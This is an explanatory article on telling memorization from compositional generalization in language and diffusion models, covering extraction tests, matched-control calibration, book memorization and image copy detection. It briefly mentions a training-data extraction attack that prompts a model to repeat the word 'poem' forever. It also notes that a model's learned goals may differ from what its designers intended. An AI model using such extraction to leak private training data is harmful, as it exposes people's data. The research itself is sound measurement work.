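# Telling memorization from compositional generalization in generative models, and what the tests show about learned goals

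## What copying and composing mean in a generative model

A generative model is a computer program that learns from a collection of examples and then produces new examples of the same kind. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, describe the aim as producing new examples that appear to come from the same source as the old ones. Chatbots and image generators use generative models.

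A generative model can produce a good output in two ways. It may have stored something close to that output during training, or it may have learned separate parts and how to combine them, then built the output from those. The output alone is often not enough to tell which happened. The difference matters for copyright and privacy, because the model can reproduce stored text, and for how far people can trust the model with requests unlike those in its training.

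### Text and images

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. To write, the program picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on everything before it:

P(passage | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

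A passage's probability falls quickly as the passage gets longer. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) works through an example in which every token has a probability of 90 percent. A passage of 50 tokens then has a probability of about 0.5 percent, and one of 100 tokens about 0.003 percent. If a long passage still has a high probability, it may simply be easy to guess, like the numbers from one to fifty. Otherwise, the model probably kept something of it from training.

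Memorization means that a model stores information about a specific training example and therefore gives that example an unusually high probability compared with similar text that was not in the training data. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) uses the word in this sense and reserves "extraction" for getting a model to reproduce the memorized example. The extent of memorization varies widely. The 2025 study of books tested 14 language models on 200 books and found that most of the models had not memorized most of the books. But one of them, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, reproduced the first *Harry Potter* novel almost word for word from its opening few words.

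Diffusion models produce most AI-generated images. Training gradually adds random noise to real images until only noise remains, and a neural network learns to reverse the process. To generate an image, the program starts from fresh noise and removes a little at a time, so the rough layout appears first and the fine detail later. A label or written description, given to the network as an extra input, steers the result.

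### Ten colours and ten shapes

Suppose each image shows one coloured shape, and there are 10 colours and 10 shapes, which makes 100 possible pairs. The model is trained on labelled pictures of 30 pairs, chosen so that every colour and every shape appears at least once. The other 70 pairs never appear in training.

Colours and shapes are the units here. A unit is a part that can recur in many wholes. In other settings it might be a word, an image patch or a skill.

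One possible model stores the 30 training pictures in a table. When asked for a pair in the table, it returns that picture. When asked for a green star, which isn't in the table, it returns the closest picture, perhaps a green circle or a red star. This is lookup, which handles a new case by its resemblance to stored cases and has no rule for combining parts. Because training covered every colour and every shape, the table always has a picture with the right colour or the right shape, but it has no picture with both for any of the 70 new pairs, so the model gets them all wrong.

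In a fair test, an answer is correct only if both the colour and the shape are right. Each of those 70 wrong answers gets one of the two right, so scoring colour and shape separately would give the table an average of 50 percent.

A second model stores 20 parts, the 10 colours and the 10 shapes, and one rule: fill the requested shape with the requested colour. It gets all 70 new pairs right. This is compositional generalization, the correct handling of new combinations of known units by a rule for combining them. In an example from *Evaluating Compositional Generalisation in VLMs and Diffusion Models* (Boulbarss, 2025), an image-recognition model that has learned "cyan" from cyan cones and "cube" from green cubes should also recognise a cyan cube. Composition also needs less storage. With 1,000 colours and 1,000 shapes, a complete table would need a million entries, while the compositional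 model would need 2,000 parts.

On the 30 training pairs the two models perform identically. Only the withheld pairs separate them.

Memorization, or what a model stores about its training examples, is easy to confuse with lookup, which is one way it can respond to new requests. A model can store a great deal about its training examples and still handle new requests by applying a rule.

Real networks fall between the two ideals. Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, trained diffusion models from scratch on almost exactly this task, with 4 or 8 shapes, 8 or 16 colours and about 15,000 images per run. Every colour and shape appeared in training, and an image counted as correct only if both were right. What mattered was how many colours each shape had appeared in:

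| Training colours per shape (average) | Accuracy on withheld pairs |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 40% |
| 4 | 59% to 100% |
| 6 or more | 100% |

The 30 pairs of the worked example give three colours per shape, so a real diffusion model trained on them would probably fall in the unreliable zone, where results depend heavily on chance. In the smallest grid, with two colours per shape, three training runs that differed only in their random starting point averaged 38 percent, with a standard deviation just as large. The same 30 pairs could therefore produce a model that composes fairly well on one run and something close to a lookup table on the next.

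Some kinds of unit are also harder to recombine than others. *When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (2026) reports that models fail more as training omits more combinations, and that spatial relations are harder to recombine than counts, which are harder than attributes such as colour.

Composition is also limited to new combinations of known units. Sethi and colleagues trained models to draw an arrow at a requested position and angle, using four angles and 75 percent of the position-angle combinations. The models drew every withheld combination of known positions and angles correctly. When given an angle outside the training range, they still put the arrow in the right place, but they drew nearly all of the arrows at the closest angle from training. So the same network can compose known units and still do something like lookup when it is given an unknown one.

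### Memorizing and learning the rule at once

A model can memorize some training examples and still learn a rule, so signs of memorization are not always evidence against a learned rule. Suppose one of the 30 training pictures has the wrong label, so that "blue star" goes with a picture of a yellow star. A model could store this one mistake, repeat it on request, and still colour everything else correctly by the rule.

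Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) produced this situation on purpose in *To grok or not to grok*. Their task was modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock. It too is a grid of pairs with a rule behind it. They trained small networks on part of the addition table after replacing some of the answers with random ones. In one setting, a network trained on half of the table, with 35 percent of those answers randomized. It reproduced the wrong answers from training and also scored close to 100 percent on pairs it had never seen.

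They could also separate the two abilities inside the network. Some neurons had weights that rose and fell in a regular wave, a pattern that lets a network do modular addition exactly. Others had no such pattern. When the researchers removed the irregular neurons, the network lost the memorized mistakes and kept the rule. Removing the regular neurons had the opposite effect. This evidence is unusually clean, and the researchers could get it only because mathematicians already knew what the rule should look like in the weights. For most tasks nobody knows this, and Doshi and colleagues say it is generally very difficult to know whether a network has memorized examples, understood the rule, or both.

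English speakers form "jumped" by rule but have to remember "went". Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) use this example in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* to motivate a mathematical model in which a fraction of the training labels are random, and so can only be memorized, while the rest follow a hidden rule. No setting of a simple linear classifier gives low error on both the rule and the random facts. Some models with many more adjustable parameters can largely do both, because part of their capacity can follow the rule while the rest stores the exceptions. Extra capacity does not guarantee this, however. Of two such models the paper compares, one fitted the random labels almost perfectly while still predicting well on new cases, and the other could not do both.

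Memorizing exceptions can protect a general rule. *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* gives the example of penguins. A model that changed its general concept of a bird to fit penguins might do worse on all the other birds, so it is better off memorizing penguins separately. The essay also describes how memorization can cause errors. When researchers alter a famous brainteaser so that its logic becomes trivial, language models often give the memorized answer to the original. A model may therefore reason well on most questions but still repeat a memorized answer when a question closely resembles one it has seen.

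### New images from averages

The opposite inference, from a new output to a learned rule, is no safer. Diffusion models supply the clearest counterexample.

The task that a diffusion model trains on has an optimal solution that, for any finite set of training images, can be written as a formula without a neural network. Given a noisy image, the formula takes a weighted average of all the training images, giving more weight to nearer ones, and moves the noisy image towards that average. When there is a lot of noise, many training images contribute. As the noise falls, the nearest one dominates the average, so the process always ends on a training image.

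Chen (2025), in *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models*, analyses a training set of only two numbers, −1 and 1. For a noisy value x and noise of variance t, the weighted average is tanh(x/t), which always lies between −1 and 1. When x = 0.2 and t = 1, the average is about 0.2, which is not close to either training number. When t falls to 0.05, the average is 0.999, and the value moves toward 1. The final output is always one of the two training numbers.

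*Closed-Form Diffusion Models* (Scarvelis, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Solomon, 2023) blurs the formula slightly by averaging its result over small random shifts of the noisy image, so that the second- and third-nearest training examples also affect the result. The outputs then settle on averages of small groups of training examples. These outputs are new, even though the generator that made them was never trained. In the image experiments, the averaging takes place on compressed codes from an existing neural network, which also turns the codes back into pictures. Those results therefore include some learned structure, although the generating step itself only blends stored examples.

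Trained networks may do something similar. Chen shows that a small network trained with a standard penalty on large weights learns a function close to the blurred formula, and in the two-number case that formula produces values spread along the line from −1 to 1. The proofs concern very simple data, so they show that blending can produce new outputs but provide little evidence about how much of a large image generator's originality comes from it.

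Blending differs from composing. In the worked example, averaging a picture of a green circle with one of a red star produces a muddy overlap of the two figures. That image is not in the training set, but it is not a green star either. To produce a green star, a model has to separate the circle's colour from its shape and apply that colour to the star.

### Novelty and fidelity

*Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (Marion and Wu, 2026) separates two properties that are often both called "generalization": novelty, which means that the outputs are not copies of training data, and fidelity, which means that they match the true distribution of the data in quality and variety. It is easy to get one without the other. A program that outputs pure noise has perfect novelty but no fidelity, while one that copies its training set has high fidelity but no novelty.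 The cases so far compare as follows for the request "green star".

| Method | Output | Novel? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | static | yes | no |
| Lookup | a stored green circle or red star | no | a proper picture, wrong pair |
| Blending | an overlap of the two | yes | no |
| Composition | a green star | yes | yes |

Common quality scores do not distinguish copying from originality. Marion and Wu trained diffusion models on between 2,048 and 16,384 small photographs and measured how far the generated images, taken as a group, lay from the training photographs and from a separate test set. The two distances stayed almost equal even as the models shifted from producing new images to producing copies. This is expected when both sets come from the same source, because a copy of a training photograph resembles the test photographs as well as any real photograph does.

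They also suggest why large image models rarely reach the copying stage. The number of training steps before copying begins grows in proportion to the number of training images, so training on a very large collection stops long before that point.

Even novelty and fidelity together do not prove composition. A model that drew its 30 familiar pairs at slightly different sizes would produce new, good pictures but might still fail on the green star.

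### Why the distinction matters for goals

The same ambiguity arises for a learned goal, meaning whatever a trained model's behaviour is directed at, which may differ from what its designers intended. Training covers finitely many situations, and the model's behaviour in all the others depends on how it generalizes. Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2021), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, point out that data never fully determine how to generalize: if every "dax" in training is a green diamond and every "fep" a purple circle, the examples don't determine what to call a green circle. Similarly, an assistant might be trained on frank answers to customers about lost orders and gentle answers to people in distress. Its behaviour on these cases could be the same whether it follows the nearest training case or has learned frankness and gentleness as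 separate values, with some way of combining them. But it will eventually meet a distressed customer whose order is lost. If it follows the nearest training case, its answer may depend on whether the message reads more like a complaint or a plea for help. If it has learned separate values and a way to combine them, its designers have a better chance of predicting the answer.

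## Extracting training text and ruling out predictable text

To look for memorized text in a language model, researchers prompt it with the beginning of a training passage and check whether it produces the rest. For example, they might split a 100-token passage into a 50-token prefix, which they use as the prompt, and a 50-token suffix. They then either let the model continue the prefix and compare the result with the suffix, or compute the probability that the model would produce exactly that suffix. The second method requires no text generation, because a single run of the whole passage through the model gives the probability of each token in the suffix.

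Since a suffix can also get a high probability by being easy to guess, the test is worth little until something rules that out.

### From exact matches to probabilities

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues ran the first such study of a large language model, *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021). They called a string extractable if some prompt made it the model's most likely continuation. They recognized that this definition was too broad, because a model told to repeat a sentence will usually do so, which would make any sentence extractable. They therefore used only short prompts. Many high-probability outputs were also trivial, such as the numbers from 1 to 100 or "I love you" repeated many times. To filter these out, they compared the model's probability with a smaller model's, or with how far a compression program could shrink the text, and kept only outputs to which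 the model gave unexpectedly high probability.

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues, 2023) helped make the prefix-and-suffix version standard. This version uses greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. It counts a passage as extracted if the output matches the suffix exactly, and as not extracted otherwise. The paper found more extraction from larger models and for passages repeated often in the training data.

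Greedy decoding misses a good deal of memorized text. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), Cooper, Lemley and colleagues give an example from *The Great Gatsby*. When Llama 1 13B samples from the 40 most probable tokens at each step, it produces the exact suffix of a passage with probability 0.1431, about one time in seven. The greedy test counts this as a failure because the greedy continuation differs slightly from the book. In *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2025), Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues developed an approach that detects such cases by computing the suffix's probability.

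The greedy continuation in this example was itself almost right, and it had a probability of 0.1477. Another close variant had 0.0671. A near-verbatim test adds such variants together, which here gives at least 0.358. It typically accepts any continuation within five edits of the true suffix, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one token. (Images and examples from alignment fine-tuning call for looser measures of similarity, which bring problems of their own.)

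With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, replacing at most two tokens in a 50-token suffix gives more than a trillion variants, too many to add up their probabilities one by one. The near-verbatim study therefore uses a beam search, which keeps only the 20 or so most probable partial continuations at each step. Adding the probabilities of the finished continuations that are close enough to the suffix gives a lower bound on the total probability of a near match. The search takes about as much computation as drawing 20 samples, whereas a reliable estimate from random sampling can take 100,000 samples. For the model OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia passages, counting near matches raised the share of passages above a cut-off probability of 0.001 from 1.42 to 2.57 percent.

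All of these refinements make the test more sensitive, but they don't exclude passages that are easy to guess, and the test may therefore detect more of those too.

### Why a match is not enough

In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues use a deliberately silly experiment to show that a model can reproduce training text without having memorized it. They gave a version of OLMo 2 32B 3,000 passages from its training data and told it to repeat them, which it did exactly in 70.1 percent of cases. Because the model was copying from the prompt, the rate was about the same, 70.6 percent, for 3,000 Wikipedia passages from after its training ended.

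Even serious methods can count a sentence as memorized when the model never saw it in training. One published procedure searches for an odd-looking string of tokens that makes a model produce a chosen sentence, and it counts the sentence as memorized if the string is shorter than the sentence. With a slightly relaxed criterion for success, the procedure worked on Llama 2 13B for a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take." It also worked for something the basketball player Jalen Brunson said in 2026, years after the model was trained. The prompt for the Brunson quotation contained some of its words, which probably helped. The model may still have memorized Gretzky's line, which is all over the internet, but the procedure would have given the same result if it hadn't.

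Ordinary prefixes have the same weakness when the suffix is short. OLMo 2 32B correctly predicted a one-token suffix for 65 percent of Wikipedia passages from its training data and for 58 percent of passages not in that data.

### Matched controls and the conformal test

Cooper and colleagues correct the test by also scoring matched controls, which are passages known to be absent from training that match the tested passages in source, format and length. The prompts, decoding and scoring must also be the same for both sets. Since the model can't have memorized the controls, their scores show how high a passage can score through predictability alone.

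To turn this comparison into a decision, the researcher first picks a false-positive rate, which is how often the test may call an unseen passage memorized. The next step is to compute a conformal p-value for each passage under test. With N controls, it is

p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the passage) / (N + 1)

Suppose there are 4,999 controls and the target rate is 0.001. If two controls score at least as high as the passage, p is 3/5,000, or 0.0006, and the passage counts as memorized. It still qualifies with four such controls, when p is exactly 0.001, but not with five, when p is 0.0012. A passage must therefore score strictly above the fifth-highest control to count as memorized.

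The guarantee comes from ranking the passage's score among those of the controls. If the passage were unseen and the controls were well matched, its score would be another draw from the same pool, equally likely to land in any of the 5,000 places. Its chance of landing in the top five would therefore be 5 in 5,000. This requires no assumptions about the distribution of scores or how the model works. The comparison also handles the instruction to repeat a passage, because the controls then score as high as the training passages. The threshold rises with them, and the test gives no positive results.

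The 0.1 percent false-alarm rate applies to each unseen passage, so a researcher who tests 5,000 of them should expect about five false alarms. The rate is also an average over possible sets of controls. With about 5,000 controls, the true rate for the particular set a researcher draws will usually lie between 0.03 and 0.2 percent. With 4,999 controls, the rate cannot be set below 1 in 5,000, because a passage that beats every control still has a p-value of 1/5,000.

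### How much of Wikipedia a model has memorized

OLMo 2's training data is public, so researchers can check whether a text was in it. Cooper and colleagues took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated between January 2021 and the end of training in December 2023, and 5,000 control passages from entries dated 2024. For each passage, they used a 50-token prefix and scored suffixes of 10 and 50 tokens.

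| OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia | 10-token suffix | 50-token suffix |
|---|---|---|
| Training passages reproduced by greedy decoding | 7.54% | 0.74% |
| False-positive floor for greedy decoding | 1.84% | 0.04% |
| Probability threshold at a 0.1% false-positive rate | 0.95 | 0.0000089 |
| Training passages above the threshold, minus the false-positive rate | 1.06% | 2.64% |

The floor is the false-positive rate that the controls can establish, and for greedy decoding it depends on how many controls the model reproduces. For short suffixes, the floor is about a quarter of the apparent extraction rate of 7.54 percent. A study that tested only training passages would have attributed that entire rate to memorization. For long suffixes, the floor is close to zero. It is based on a single reproduced control, and even that one turned out to contain text from before the cut-off date.

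The calibrated rates in the last row suggest that the model memorized more long suffixes than short ones, whereas the raw rates are far higher for short suffixes. A 10-token suffix needs an average probability of about 99.5 percent per token to clear its threshold. A 50-token suffix needs only about 79 percent, because unseen text almost never sustains even that average over 50 tokens. Long suffixes therefore make it easier to distinguish memorization from guessing.

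The controls also help when comparing models of different sizes, since a larger model is better at guessing. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, with sampling from the full vocabulary, the calibrated rates for OLMo 2 were 2.74 percent for the version with 7 billion parameters, 3.68 percent for 13 billion and 3.70 percent for 32 billion. The smallest model had clearly memorized less. The other two were indistinguishable, though the largest had a higher rate when the test allowed more false positives.

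All of this depends on the controls, which can go wrong in two ways. First, they may contain training text, which makes the test too conservative. An exhaustive check found 12 such passages among the 5,000 controls. Most were among the highest-scoring controls, where they raised the threshold. Removing the 12 passages increased the calibrated rate at the strictest setting from 0.44 to 3.06 percent.

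The other kind of mismatch can lead the test to count passages as memorized when they aren't. If the controls are harder to predict than the training passages for some reason besides memorization, the threshold will be too low. Differences in date could easily have this effect. An entry from 2024 may concern people and events that are absent from the training data, while an entry from 2022 may cover things that many other training documents describe. General knowledge of a subject is unlikely to produce 50 tokens word for word, but it could raise their probability enough to pass a threshold below one in 100,000. Cooper and colleagues accept that some mismatch can remain and say that matching is always a best effort.

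### Whole books

A single book has no population to sample from, so the 2026 study scored every passage of it, using Llama 3.1 70B. The researchers took four books from the model's training data and paired each with a control, a book that the same author published after the training cut-off. For example, they paired *The Da Vinci Code* with Dan Brown's 2025 novel *The Secret of Secrets*. They first removed quotations of older text from the controls. Suzanne Collins's *Sunrise on the Reaping*, for instance, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which the model predicts well. They then slid a 100-token window along each book and scored the second half of every window given the first. They set the threshold at the highest score in the control book, rounded up to the next power of ten.

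| Book | Threshold | Share memorized | Share above 100,000 times the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | 10⁻²¹ | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | 10⁻²⁷ | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | 10⁻²⁴ | 31.3% | 28.4% |
| *Killer Instinct* | 10⁻²⁴ | effectively none | effectively none |

A 50-token passage with a probability of only 10⁻²¹ still averages about 38 percent per token. That is very high for a novelist's own prose, and no passage of *The Secret of Secrets* had a higher probability once quotations were removed.

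The book thresholds don't guarantee a particular false-positive rate, because neighbouring windows share most of their text and so aren't independent draws, and one book by the same author is at best a rough match. The shares are also somewhat inflated, since a character counts as memorized if any of the many windows covering it exceeds the threshold. Still, only one window from *Killer Instinct* exceeded the control, which is roughly what one would expect from two books that the model has learned equally poorly. Chance differences of that sort can't explain the 68.5 percent, most of which remains even when the threshold is 100,000 times higher.

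Very little of this text would appear in practice. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, so a 95 percent chance takes about 3/p attempts. A passage at the threshold for *The Da Vinci Code* would need 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which at a thousand per second would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. With a budget of 100,000 attempts per passage, 12.3 percent of the book is extractable word for word, or 18.7 percent if near matches count. Cooper and colleagues propose calling text "extractably memorized" only if it clears the threshold and can be extracted within a realistic number of attempts.

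The gap between 68.5 and 12.3 percent may matter in court. In November 2025 a German court found that ChatGPT incorporated a copy of copyrighted song lyrics, while an English court reached the opposite conclusion about the image generator Stable Diffusion. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, expect that courts applying current copyright law will find a copy inside a model only where the work is easy to extract. If they are right, 12.3 percent is the relevant figure. Lemley has represented AI companies in some of the cases they discuss.

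### The dispute over extraction as evidence

Two papers from 2025 point out that models can complete text they never saw word for word. Cooper and colleagues read both as arguing that extraction is unreliable evidence of memorization, and they reject that conclusion. The two papers make rather different arguments.

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, tested whether models could still complete text after it was deleted from their training data. They trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages, then looked for documents whose first 25 tokens made the model produce the next 25 exactly. They found about 152,000 for their 1.6-billion-parameter model. They deleted every exact copy of these 50-token sequences from the training data and trained a new model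 from scratch, which still completed up to 40 percent of them. A stricter filter deleted any stretch of text that shared at least five consecutive tokens with one of the sequences, which removed almost a third of the training data. A model trained on the remaining text still completed about 1 percent of the sequences.

The researchers searched the training data for a random sample of the sequences that passed the looser filters, and found a near-copy of every one. The sequences that passed the strictest filter were mostly patterns that any decent model can continue, such as counting in Roman numerals. They report no case of what they call "creative generalization". *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) replicated the set-up with OLMo-2-1B and found that many of the completed passages were software licences and other boilerplate, which exist in many slightly different versions.

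So the facts are hardly in dispute. Liu and colleagues challenged something narrower, the common practice of deciding whether a text was "in" the training data by looking for shared runs of tokens, and their experiment shows that this practice misses a lot. Cooper and colleagues reply that a near-copy counts as training data, so a model that completes one has still memorized something. Matched controls for the Roman numerals would be just as easy to continue, so the threshold would rise.

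The reply works less well for the second half of the paper, where Liu and colleagues fine-tuned existing models on many corrupted copies of one recent text. In one version, they replaced about half of the tokens in each copy at random, so different copies kept different pieces. Even a model with only half a billion parameters then produced the original word for word. Every copy was far more than five edits from the original, so by the usual near-verbatim standard the text was never in the training data, yet it would exceed any threshold set by ordinary controls. It is fair to say that the model memorized the text, because the copies together contained all of it, but "memorized" then no longer refers to any one training example. The researchers had to construct the copies deliberately and did not manage to produce the effect with natural data, so it is more a problem for the definition of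 memorization than for the Wikipedia or book results.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, object on more general grounds. A model can give the right answer to a sum it has never seen. If the training data happen to contain the question "What is 2¹⁰⁰?" with its 31-digit answer, a correct answer doesn't show that the model stored that example, since it might have done the arithmetic. They propose to measure memorization by comparing the trained model with a reference model that stands for general knowledge of the language:

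memorized bits = log₂ [ larger of the two models' probabilities / reference model's probability ]

If the reference model gives a passage a probability of 1 in 1,024 and the trained model gives it 1 in 2, the trained model has memorized 9 bits of it. If both models can calculate 2¹⁰⁰, they give the answer similar probabilities, so the measured memorization is close to zero bits. Morris and colleagues trained models on random strings, which contain nothing to learn except the strings themselves, and estimate that GPT-type models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter.

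This looks more like another version of the repair than a rejection of extraction. Both methods subtract what a capable model could have guessed. Morris and colleagues do this by comparing two models on the same text, while Cooper and colleagues compare one model's results on two sets of texts. Each method has its own weakness. In their experiments on real text, Morris and colleagues used a larger reference model trained on a superset of the same data. If that model had also memorized a famous passage, the formula would count the passage as general knowledge.

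The critics are right that a match alone proves little. But a long suffix that scores far above well-matched controls is good evidence of memorization, and neither paper gives a reason to doubt that.

### What extraction leaves open

A failed extraction doesn't show that the model has forgotten a passage or never saw it. The conformal test limits false positives but not false negatives. The passage from *The Great Gatsby* failed the exact greedy test but passed another test on the same model. More than half of *The Da Vinci Code* clears the memorization threshold but would not come out word for word in 100,000 attempts. Short texts are especially hard to detect, because the threshold for 10 tokens is so close to certainty that a model could have memorized a phone number and still fail.

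Whether a model reproduces its training text also depends on the prompt and on how the model generates text. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) extracted training data with prompts unrelated to it, such as a request to repeat the word "poem" forever. In *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied models that start from a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps. One such model, LLaDA-8B, recovered an exact email address from its training data when it filled in the blanks gradually, but got it wrong when it filled them all at once, although its weights were the same both times.

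Extraction results also can't show that a model doesn't compose, because they measure whether it reproduces particular training passages, not how it handles new requests. The networks that memorized wrong sums still learned modular addition, and a language model that recites chapters of a thriller may likewise handle new sentences by rule. A model that yields no training text might still answer new requests by their loose resemblance to old ones.

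It can be hard to tell whether a single completion was copied or composed. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, one of the sequences that the model still completed after their deletion from the training data came from a genealogy website. The prompt ended with a question about where "the Irish McSweeney family" came from, and the model correctly continued with questions about the McSweeney crest and coat of arms. The site uses the same wording for other surnames, with a copyright notice whose year varies. The model may have repeated another copy of the McSweeney page, with a different year, that remained in the training data. Or it may have learned the template and filled in the surname from the prompt, which would be a small example of composition. Distinguishing these explanations would require a surname that appears elsewhere in the training data but never in that template.

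## Comparing generated images with their nearest training images

An image generator can reproduce a training image with a slightly different crop, colour or sharpness, so a test that requires an exact match would miss many copies. Researchers instead use a neural network to convert every image into an embedding, a list of numbers that describes what the image looks like. For each generated image, they find the training image with the most similar embedding. They usually measure similarity with cosine similarity, which is 1 for two embeddings that point in the same direction and about 0 for unrelated ones. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, they count the generated image as a copy.

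### Embeddings and thresholds

Whether a generated image is judged a copy of its nearest training image depends heavily on the embedding used to compare them. *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* (Somepalli, Singla and colleagues, 2022) compared ten embeddings before using any of them to look for copies. Some of the test collections contained artificial copies, such as an object cut out of one photograph, altered and pasted into another. Others tested ordinary image search, such as finding the same toy in a different place. SSCD, a network trained to detect altered copies, scored 67 out of 100 on one set of pasted objects, while CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, scored 20. On the toys and similar products, CLIP scored 73 and SSCD 54. An embedding that is good at recognizing what an image shows may therefore be poor at detecting that part of it is a copy.

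Whole-image distances also handle partial copies poorly. Suppose a generated picture contains a car from one photograph and a tree from another. If the picture is very close to both photographs, the photographs must also be close to each other, even though they have nothing in common. Somepalli and colleagues therefore also tried cutting each embedding into chunks, comparing the chunks separately and keeping the highest similarity. This version found more varied matches, including some that shared content but few exact pixels.

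The same researchers also generated 9,000 images with Stable Diffusion 1.4, using captions from its training data. About 170 of them, or 1.88 percent, exceeded a threshold of 0.5 for SSCD similarity with some training image, and these included many obvious copies of objects and backgrounds. For another model, trained on the labelled photographs of ImageNet, no similarity exceeded 0.65. Its highest-scoring outputs, in classes such as bananas and theatre curtains, closely resembled training photographs but were not exact copies. Photographs of bananas look much alike, so a given score is weaker evidence of copying for bananas than for a busy street.

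The 1.88 percent figure is rough. Somepalli and colleagues searched 12 million images, less than 0.6 percent of the training data, so they could have missed copies of other images. For example, Stable Diffusion reproduced Edvard Munch's *The Scream*, which was in the training data but outside the part they searched. However, captions taken from the training data may prompt more copying than ordinary requests do.

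*Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues, 2025) uses a different rule, which adjusts for subjects that look alike. It counts an image as a copy if the distance to its nearest training image is less than a third of the distance to its second nearest. An image with distances of 2 and 10 would count as a copy, but one with distances of 8 and 10 would not. Among the bananas, both distances are similarly small, so the ratio stays high. The rule fails when the training data contain the same picture twice, because a perfect copy is then equally close to both. This is a serious weakness for images from the web. The training images that Stable Diffusion matched most closely appeared 34 times on average in the collection that Somepalli and colleagues searched.

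### Are the outputs closer than fresh images would be?

Even a perfect generator would sometimes produce an image close to a training image, just as a new photograph might. Meehan, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta (2020), in *A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models*, therefore compare generated images with new real images that the model never saw, which serve the same purpose as matched controls for text. Their test measures the distance from each generated image and each new real image to its nearest training image, then estimates the probability that this distance is larger for a random generated image than for a random new real image. For a perfect generator, this probability is one half. If it is well below one half, the model is producing images too close to its training data.

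Suppose there are five generated images, at distances 1, 2, 3, 6 and 9, and five fresh ones, at distances 5, 7, 8, 10 and 12. The test sorts all ten:

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 12 |
| Image | generated | generated | generated | fresh | generated | fresh | fresh | generated | fresh | fresh |

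The ranks of the generated images add up to 1 + 2 + 3 + 5 + 8 = 19. The lowest possible sum for five images is 15, and the difference, U = 4, is the number of pairs in which the generated image is farther away than the fresh one. There are 25 pairs, so the estimated probability is 4/25, or 0.16. To judge whether chance could explain this, the test converts U into a z-score, where m is the number of generated images and n the number of fresh ones:

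z = (U − mn/2) / √(mn(m + n + 1)/12) = (4 − 12.5) / 4.8 ≈ −1.8

With only five images on each side, a perfect generator would give a U of 4 or less about once in 21 attempts, so this is weak evidence. The z-score is only reliable with more than 20 images on each side. With 50 on each side and the same proportion of pairs, z would be about −5.9, which would be very unlikely to happen by chance.

A model may copy one kind of image and draw another kind badly, and the two faults can cancel out in the overall score. Suppose the ten images above are all faces, and the model also generates landscapes. The fresh landscapes have the same distances as the fresh faces, but the generated ones are distorted and lie at 6, 13, 14, 15 and 16. Among all 20 images, the generated one is farther away in exactly 50 of 100 pairs, so z is zero. Meehan and colleagues therefore use a clustering program to divide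 the images into regions and test each region separately. Here the faces score −1.8 and the landscapes +1.8. Their summary statistic is a weighted average of the regional scores, which is again zero in this example, so the regional scores matter too. In a network that generated handwritten digits, they found one region with a score of −8.54 and another with +3.30.

Testing region by region requires a lot of fresh data. When Meehan and colleagues tested BigGAN, an image generator, on photographs of coffee, soap bubbles and schooners, they had only 50 fresh photographs per class, enough for three regions. The scores still suggested copying at most settings. *Data-Copying in Generative Models* (2023) points out that clustering can also miss copies, because a model might copy in regions too irregular for the clustering program to find. It gives an example in which poor samples elsewhere offset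 copies of scattered training points in the average.

The test also has little power to detect rare copying. If one output in 100 is an exact copy and the rest are perfect, the probability falls only from 0.5 to 0.495. Even with 10,000 images on each side, z would be about −1.2. A nearest-neighbour check with a threshold would find about 100 copies in the same set.

### Training two networks on separate images

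Another approach is to change the training data and see whether the outputs change. In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) trained pairs of diffusion models on photographs of faces. The two models in each pair had the same design but no training images in common, and the researchers had filtered out duplicates. The researchers then gave both models the same starting noise. The models should have produced different faces if they had memorized their training images, but much the same face if both had learned what faces in general look like.

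| Training images per network | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Each network produces near-copies of its own training images |
| 1,000 | Outputs resemble a training image, with distortions in places |
| 100,000 | Both networks produce nearly the same face, unlike their training images |

The last result is stronger evidence against memorization than a large distance between a generated image and its nearest training image. A blend of a few training images can also be far from each of them, but two networks trained on no images in common would not be expected to produce the same blend. With 100,000 training faces, the choice of faces had little effect on what the networks learned.

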